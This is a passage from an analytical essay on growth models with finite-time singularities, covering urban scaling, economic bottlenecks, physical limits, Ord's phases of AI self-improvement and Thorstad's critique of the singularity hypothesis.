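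But some other constant must change, because otherwise the city would stay on its old curve. The length of the next cycle depends on how fast the city grows after the innovation. If every innovation brought growth back to 2% a year, with β and b unchanged, all the cycles would be equally long. The prediction of ever shorter intervals therefore needs evidence about how innovations affect growth, as well as an exponent above 1. The 2007 paper offered the history of New York, whose population had gone through successively shorter periods of acceleration, but one city is not much evidence for a general law.

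### Which exponent, and for which city?

The date of the pole depends on which exponent we use and which cities we include. With 2% growth and negligible upkeep, the pole is 185 years away using the exponent for patents and 417 years away using the one for wages. *On the scaling of functional spaces, from smart cities to cloud computing* (2016) quotes exponents for British patents of 1.13 ± 0.1 for all cities and 0.99 ± 0.1 for small ones. The first estimate implies a pole about 220 to 1,670 years away, and the second is compatible with no pole.

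Even an accurately measured exponent above 1 wouldn't settle whether there is a pole. *The hypothesis of urban scaling* (2013) considers output per head that rises with the logarithm of city size instead of as a power, in which case the population grows double-exponentially, without a pole. Suppose output per head is proportional either to N^0.15 or to ln(N/1,000), where N is the city's population. Under both formulas, a city of 10 million has twice the output per head of a city of 100,000. For a city of a million, the formulas differ by only 6%, much less than two real cities of the same size usually differ.

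The measured exponent also depends on where researchers draw a city's boundary. Tan (2016) notes in *A Generalized Population Dynamics Model of a City* that the exponent is consistent across cities only if the boundary captures how a city functions, for instance by including commuter suburbs. *Intra-settlement scaling across the urban–rural continuum* (2026) finds that adding thinly populated outskirts often moves exponents that are below 1 closer to 1. Researchers should therefore fix their boundaries before they see the exponent, so that they cannot choose the boundaries that give the result they expect.

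A larger dispute is whether differences between cities today can show how a single city will change. Suppose output at any moment is proportional to N^1.15, where N is a city's population, but better technology also raises output by 2% a year in every city. A city whose population grows by 1% a year then increases its output by about 3.15% a year. Someone who knew only that city's history would calculate an exponent of 3.15 instead of 1.15. In a city with a constant population, the calculated exponent would be infinite.

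*Cross-sectional Urban Scaling Fails in Predicting Temporal Growth of Cities* (2019) presents the sceptical case, as its title indicates. Bettencourt and several colleagues replied in 2020 that exponents estimated from a city's history mix the effect of size with improvements that reach all cities, so they prefer comparisons between cities. My example supports their point about measurement, but the growth equation also requires that adding people to a city raises output per head. If productive people prefer large cities, the comparison would show an exponent above 1 even if growth made nobody more productive.

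We can also test the growth equation directly against city populations. If β is 1.15 and a city of 100,000 grows by 2% a year, a city of a million with the same constants should grow by at least 2.8%. *Large cities lose their growth advantage as countries urbanize* (Musso, Rybski and colleagues, 2026) measured this advantage in 99 countries between 1975 and 2025, using satellite data and the same definition of a city throughout. In the median country, a city ten times larger grew only about 0.3 percentage points a year faster.

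Musso and colleagues find that large cities also lose their growth advantage as more of a country's people live in cities, which is the opposite of acceleration towards a pole. In the United States, where their data go back to 1850, large cities at first grew much faster than small ones, but the difference later almost disappeared. The same happened in South Korea.

Their definition separates some suburbs from their cities, which makes large cities seem to grow more slowly, but correcting for this changes little. They studied population, not output, so larger cities could still be getting richer faster. In that case the scaling law could hold, but the equation that turns extra output into extra residents would still fail.

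### Testing the analogy point by point

The table compares the three uses of the analogy with a magnet near its critical point.

| | Magnet | Adams | Johansen and Sornette | Cities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What plays the part of temperature? | Temperature | Acceleration | Time | Population |
| One system or many? | Many | One | One world economy and its share markets | Thousands |
| Is an exponent predicted in advance? | Yes | No, he assumed a rule | No, p is 1.4 or 1.9 for population, against 1 in Kremer's model | No, theory followed measurement |
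| What would count against it? | No peak near the predicted temperature | No new phases by 1921 | Unclear | Large cities growing no faster than small ones |

Experimenters can set a magnet's temperature, but Adams replaced temperature with acceleration, which is what he wanted to explain. Time, another possible substitute, has a value that doesn't depend on the theory, but nobody can hold a society at ten years before its pole to study it.

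Population is the closest analogue to temperature, because we can compare cities of very different sizes. However, N^1.15 rises smoothly from villages to megacities, so the scaling law has no critical size at which a different kind of behaviour begins. The pole appears only if we also assume that cities use their output to grow. Researchers can therefore test the exponent by comparing thousands of cities, but to observe a transition they would also have to follow cities through one.

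*Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening* describes cities as a new "universality class", physicists' term for systems that have the same critical exponents but are made of different materials. The evidence for this is weaker than in physics. *Superlinear Scaling for Innovation in Cities* (2008) noted that researchers had measured exponents above 1 but could not satisfactorily explain them, and offered a network model that gives a reasonable range. According to Tan, later theory gives about 1.17 for production and growth. That is a prediction for cities measured afterwards, but the earlier figures of 1.12 for wages and 1.27 for patents lie on either side of it.

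The two modern theories also differ on innovation. In the urban theory, a big enough innovation postpones the pole. Johansen and Sornette argue that further innovations of the familiar kind cannot prevent the end of the present era, because innovation is part of the feedback that produces the pole. To decide between the theories, we would need to know whether growth after each major invention continued on the old curve or started on a new one, which a list of past inventions doesn't show.

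### A claim only about the old regime

The best reply to these objections is that the analogy was never meant to describe the next society. Johansen and Sornette say that a population cannot become infinite. They take the pole to show that the old pattern of growth has to end, and they think rounding makes that end smoother without preventing it. They therefore suggest very different sequels, including a severe recession, a balance with nature, a society devoted to knowledge, and the settlement of other planets followed by another singularity centuries later.

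This reply answers the complaint that nothing infinite happened. It also fits the end of accelerating population growth, although that had happened three decades before they published. But every equation with a pole has to fail before reaching it, so the analogy is useful only if it also helps predict how early or how abruptly the old regime ends. A physicist can calculate the width of the rounding from the size of a magnet. The nearest equivalent for population is Yakovenko's use of the human lifespan, which at least makes a slowdown several decades before the pole plausible.

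Near a magnet's critical point, even distant parts change together, but countries changed at different times. Birth rates began to fall around 1880 in the richest countries and only about a century later in much of Africa, where the population is still growing by more than 2% a year. This looks much more like many separate demographic transitions, each depending on local incomes, child mortality and contraception, than like one world approaching a critical point.

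## What can stop or redirect growth before the asymptote?

Growth heading towards a pole has to leave that path before the pole's date. It may level off, slow down or turn into decline, depending on what limits it. A limit on how fast a quantity can grow often takes effect long before any limit on how large it can become.

### Five endings from one starting point

Suppose that A starts at 100, initially grows at 2% a year and follows dA/dt = 0.0002A², which has a pole in year 50. By year 25, A has reached 200 and is growing by 8 a year, or 4%. The table shows five ways its growth could change at that point, all starting from the same level and yearly increase.

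| Change in year 25 | dA/dt from then on | Resulting curve | Year 50 | Year 75 | Year 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0002A² | Hyperbola with a pole | infinite | – | – |
| The growth rate hits a ceiling | 0.04A | Exponential | 544 | 1,478 | 4,017 |
| The feedback breaks | 0.57√A | Growth at a falling percentage rate | 450 | 800 | 1,250 |
| The yearly increase hits a ceiling | 8 | Straight line | 400 | 600 | 800 |
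| The level approaches a ceiling | 0.08A(1 − A/400) | Plateau at 400 | 352 | 393 | 399 |
| A uses up its support | hA, with h falling | Peak, then decline | 388 | 305 | 114 |

In the last row, the growth rate h starts at 4% and falls each year by 0.1 percentage points for every 250 units of A, because A uses up a stock it needs, such as groundwater. A peaks at 400 in year 56.

A ceiling on the growth rate removes the pole but leaves growth exponential. The human birth rate sets such a ceiling, which von Foerster's population curve would have reached in 2007. Population could then have kept growing at about 5% a year if nothing else had intervened. A ceiling on the yearly increase slows growth more. If shipyards can build only 50 ships a year and no ship is ever scrapped, the fleet grows linearly, however fast demand rises.

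A feedback loop breaks when one step stops responding to the step before it. This happened to world population in the demographic transition, when higher incomes no longer led to more children. In the table, the returns exponent drops from 2 to 0.5. Each year's increase in A is still larger than the last, but A's percentage growth rate falls.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* models a ceiling on the level of A with the general form dA/dt = f(A) − g(A). The damping term g is negligible at first but grows to equal f at some level, where growth stops. Improvements may run out, or a system may become too large and complex to improve further. Ord thinks today's chips, neural networks and training data could each stop growth far below the best that physics allows. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world and could not predict chaotic systems, so he warns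 against assuming that an intelligence explosion would end in something all-knowing.

In year 50, the path that ends in decline is higher than the one that ends in a plateau, so a high level is no evidence that growth has lasting support.

### Ord's four phases

Ord thinks AI progress could go through several of these patterns in turn. His main assumption is that the generation time of the feedback loop can fall a long way but not to zero, which by his theorem rules out a pole.

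Suppose each loop improves AI by 10% and takes a year while people do the research. As AI takes over the work, each loop takes 10% less time than the one before, down to a minimum of one month. Suppose also that AI can improve at most a millionfold.

| Phase | Generation time | Growth per year | Shape of the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| People do the research | 12 months | 10% | Exponential |
| AI takes over | Falls from 12 months to 1 | Rises from 10% to about 210% | Faster than exponential |
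| AI does the research | 1 month | About 210% | Exponential |
| Improvements run out | 1 month | Falls towards zero | Levels off |

If the loops could keep getting shorter, there would be a pole ten years after the takeover begins. With the one-month minimum, the acceleration ends after about nine years, when AI has improved tenfold and its ceiling is still 100,000 times higher. Getting near the ceiling then takes roughly another ten years. A model with a pole could fit the years of shortening loops very well and still be wrong about what follows.

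The order of the phases depends on the numbers. If AI could improve only fivefold, it would reach its ceiling while the loops were still getting shorter. If each loop added a fixed amount instead of 10%, growth would become linear once the loops reached their minimum length.

Ord expects a minimum because the fast loops cover only a small part of AI research. Rewriting the scaffold, the software that lets a model plan and use tools, can take seconds. Improving the main training process takes months, and developing the next generation of chip-printing machines takes decades. An AI that kept rewriting its own scaffold would probably soon run out of improvements if the model inside stayed the same. This seems a good argument for a minimum above zero, but we can't tell from it whether the minimum is a day or a year.

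### Why the slowest input matters most

Growth can also slow because a fast-growing input depends on a slower one. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones treat the economy as a collection of tasks that are poor substitutes for each other. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If σ is below 1, every task is essential.

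Consider a restaurant that needs both cooking and serving. If the two are equally important and σ is 0.5, the number of meals is

Y = 2/(1/X₁ + 1/X₂)

where X₁ is cooking and X₂ is serving. If both start at 1, so does Y. Ten times as much cooking raises Y to 1.82, and a hundred times as much raises it to 1.98. Even infinite cooking only doubles the number of meals. But once cooking has risen a hundredfold, doubling the serving nearly doubles the number of meals again. A pole in one input therefore need not produce a pole in the total.

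Aghion and colleagues point out that computers have become about 10¹¹ times faster since the Second World War, yet economic growth has not accelerated. Power stations have improved much less, and Carnot's theorem limits the share of their heat they can turn into electricity. Similarly, in Aghion and colleagues' equations, machine intelligence could become infinite while output stayed finite, if physical tasks remained essential and intelligence could not improve them enough.

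They also describe how incentives could limit growth. Inventors earn money from an invention until a better one replaces it. If machines made each invention obsolete almost at once, people would have little reason to do the part of the research that only they could do, and growth would taper off.

Aghion and colleagues find that if σ is exactly 1, output can become infinite in finite time even though people still do some of the tasks. Their published proof contained an error, which Philip Trammell found and corrected. If σ is below 1, they find that output can grow exponentially when machines take over a constant share of the remaining tasks each year.

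### How much could bottlenecks slow AI?

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, calculate what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changed. If those tasks account for a share s of GDP, output rises by a factor of

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

| Tasks automated | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, 2% of GDP | 1.007 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
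| Cognitive work, a third of GDP | 1.14 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Tasks worth 95% of GDP | 2.7 | 20 | 8,000 |

With Jones and Tonetti's preferred σ of 0.3, infinitely productive software would raise GDP by less than 1%. This result depends strongly on σ, as the last row shows. Their formula also holds the other tasks fixed, so it gives the size of a single jump in GDP, not a growth rate.

They then simulate growth when automation also speeds up research. In one scenario, machines continue to improve as they have in American business since 1950. Growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be without any acceleration. In the other, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as computers have. Growth approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Bottlenecks delay this point but don't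 prevent it. Income would become infinite after 23 years under a single power law with similar feedback, compared with about 40 years in the full simulation.

These numbers are preliminary and have changed between drafts. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, quotes a version in which output is 4% higher by 2040. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *Weak links and limits to economic growth*, gives 13% growth by 2040 for the fastest scenario, but expects at least 30% because he or she thinks automation will come sooner than Jones and Tonetti allow.

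A bigger problem is that they measured past automation by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over in each period. Its answers imply that machines in American business have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers. If the true rate of automation was half as high, that figure falls to 0.1 percentage points. The fast scenario also starts with growth of 4.2% in 2020, compared with 2% in the slow one, which makes its dates look early.

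Bottlenecks give a good reason to expect a delay between impressive AI and rapid economic growth. Jones argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that growth will speed up only after machines have taken over the vast majority of the tasks that hold it back. The dangers of AI could come sooner, because a system that depends on every link can fail when someone breaks just one, for instance by hacking the financial system. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) draws a similar conclusion about growth from Jones's work.

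But a bottleneck may not last. The economist William Baumol made live performance a standard example of work that machines cannot speed up, but Coey (2025) quotes him conceding that the mass media had created close substitutes for it. A string quartet still needs four players, but millions of people can hear one performance. Economists who estimate an elasticity before such a substitute exists will overstate how permanent the bottleneck is.

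### What physics rules out

At 2% a year, output grows about 3 × 10⁷⁰-fold in 8,200 years. The galaxy has about 200 billion stars, and a star like the Sun contains about 10⁵⁷ atoms, so the galaxy's stars contain roughly 10⁶⁸ atoms. Even an economy that used all of them would have to produce more than a hundred times today's world output per atom.

If the estimated number of atoms is wrong by a factor of 100, the date changes by only about 230 years. The growth rate matters much more, since output would reach the same size after about 16,300 years at 1% a year and 620 years at 30%.

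Distance makes the limit tighter. The galaxy is about 100,000 light-years across, so most of it would still be out of reach after 8,200 years. If a civilisation expanded in all directions at the speed of light, the volume it could reach would grow at a rate of 3/t a year after t years. That rate would fall below 2% after 150 years, and from then on 2% growth would require getting more and more value out of each unit of space.

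Economic output measures value, not matter, and a better medicine may contain no more atoms than an old one. The calculation must therefore also assume that people cannot find unlimited value in the same atoms. I think this assumption is safe when each atom would have to support a hundred world economies, but it comes from economics, not physics.

The argument rules out 2% growth for the next ten thousand years. It barely constrains growth over the next few centuries, because 300 years at 2% would multiply output by only 380. It doesn't even rule out a period of hyperbolic growth. On the curve with a pole in year 50, A reaches a million times its starting value only 26 minutes before the pole. If physics limited A to a millionfold increase, growth could follow the curve until the last hour. In practice, limits on speed, such as the time it takes to build factories, would stop it much earlier.

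### Thorstad's case against the singularity hypothesis

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, applies several of these limits to AI that improves itself. He rejects the claim that its intelligence would grow at an accelerating rate until it was orders of magnitude above ours. Such an extraordinary claim needs strong evidence, he argues, and there are four further reasons to doubt that the growth would last:

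- **Ideas get harder to find.** A billion dollars of research produced more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation.
- **One slow step can delay the rest.** If nine-tenths of a program's running time disappears but the rest cannot shrink, the program runs only ten times faster.
- **Hardware has physical limits.** Some transistors are only about ten atoms wide, and packing more of them together produces heat that engineers have to remove.
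- **Intelligence grows more slowly than computing power.** The number of transistors in leading chips rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

Thorstad then examines two well-known arguments for an intelligence explosion. The philosopher David Chalmers holds that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. His evidence is that Alan Turing was only somewhat more capable than the average person but designed a computer, while the average person designed nothing comparable. Thorstad objects that one example from the start of computing, when easy discoveries were plentiful, gives no evidence about whether progress would continue through many rounds of improvement.

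Nick Bostrom models an AI's rate of improvement as the effort that goes into improving it divided by the difficulty of improving it. In one of his models, the difficulty halves whenever intelligence doubles. Intelligence then doubles in 7.5 months and becomes infinite after 18 months. If the difficulty stayed constant, growth would eventually be exponential. If it doubled along with intelligence, growth would approach linear growth.

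Research productivity in chips fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, and companies kept up the pace of improvement by spending far more on research. Thorstad is right that this history undermines Bostrom's assumption of falling difficulty, which Bostrom supports by saying that computing power doubled every 18 months with roughly constant effort.

His case against an explosion in general is weaker. Ideas do get harder to find, but many models of explosive growth already include this, as he acknowledges. The outcome depends on whether better AI adds research effort faster than the remaining problems get harder. The figures for drugs can't show whether it would, because better drugs do not add drug researchers.

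The argument about computing power depends on how we measure intelligence. Thorstad cites the steady rise of chess ratings as evidence that exponential growth in computing brings only linear gains. But a chess rating is a logarithm of playing strength, so a linear rise in ratings is also an exponential rise in strength. Using a logarithmic scale doesn't remove a pole either, because if a quantity goes to infinity at a finite date, its logarithm does too.

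Ord, like Sandberg, thinks a model with a pole can be useful before it fails, perhaps over several orders of magnitude of growth. This answers the objection that nothing can grow forever, but it does not meet Thorstad's demand for evidence, since he asks about growth of two or three orders of magnitude beyond human intelligence. The speed-up that METR measured at Anthropic in 2026 is relevant evidence but covers too short a period to meet that demand.

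### Telling a limit from a change of regime

Forecasters want to know which ending has begun while there is still time to respond. For each of the five endings, the next table shows the value of A ten years after its growth changes.

| Change in year 25 | Level in year 35 | Growth rate | Yearly increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| The growth rate hits a ceiling | 298 | 4.0% | 11.9 |
| The feedback breaks | 288 | 3.3% | 9.6 |
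| A uses up its support | 285 | 3.0% | 8.6 |
| The yearly increase hits a ceiling | 280 | 2.9% | 8.0 |
| The level approaches a ceiling | 276 | 2.5% | 6.8 |

The highest and lowest levels differ by only 8%. The growth rates differ more, but we would still need very good data to distinguish a broken feedback from the early stages of decline. We can learn more by looking at what the growth depends on.

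If a shortage is stopping growth, the shortage should be visible. If a food shortage had ended the acceleration of world population, death rates should have risen. But death rates fell and people had fewer children, which points to a change in behaviour rather than a limit on resources. In a farming boom fed by groundwater, the water level in the wells would be better evidence of a shortage than the size of the harvest.

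Adding resources is another way to tell a bottleneck from a ceiling. If growth resumes when someone supplies a missing input, that input was a bottleneck. If more money, people and equipment all bring little improvement, a ceiling is more likely, though it may apply only to the current technology. Growth could continue on a new S-curve if a competing technology is still improving.

Spending can also reveal a bottleneck. When inputs are poor substitutes, the scarce one takes a growing share of spending while the abundant one becomes cheap. In Jones and Tonetti's slow scenario, capital's share of income eventually rises to 100% if machines can do every task and falls to zero if some tasks always need people. Capital's share would distinguish the two futures in the long run but may give little early warning, since their growth paths are indistinguishable for the next 75 years.

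For AI research, it would help to measure how long each feedback loop takes separately from how much it improves the system. In Ord's phases, growth is settling into a faster exponential if the loops stop getting shorter but still bring the same percentage gain. If the gains shrink while the loops take the same time, the system may be approaching a ceiling.

The best evidence for a real limit is a calculation that doesn't use the growth curve. Under Carnot's theorem, for example, a power station with steam at 600°C and cooling at 27°C can turn at most 66% of its heat into electricity. If it already converts 45%, no improvement at those temperatures can raise the electricity it gets from each unit of fuel by more than about half.
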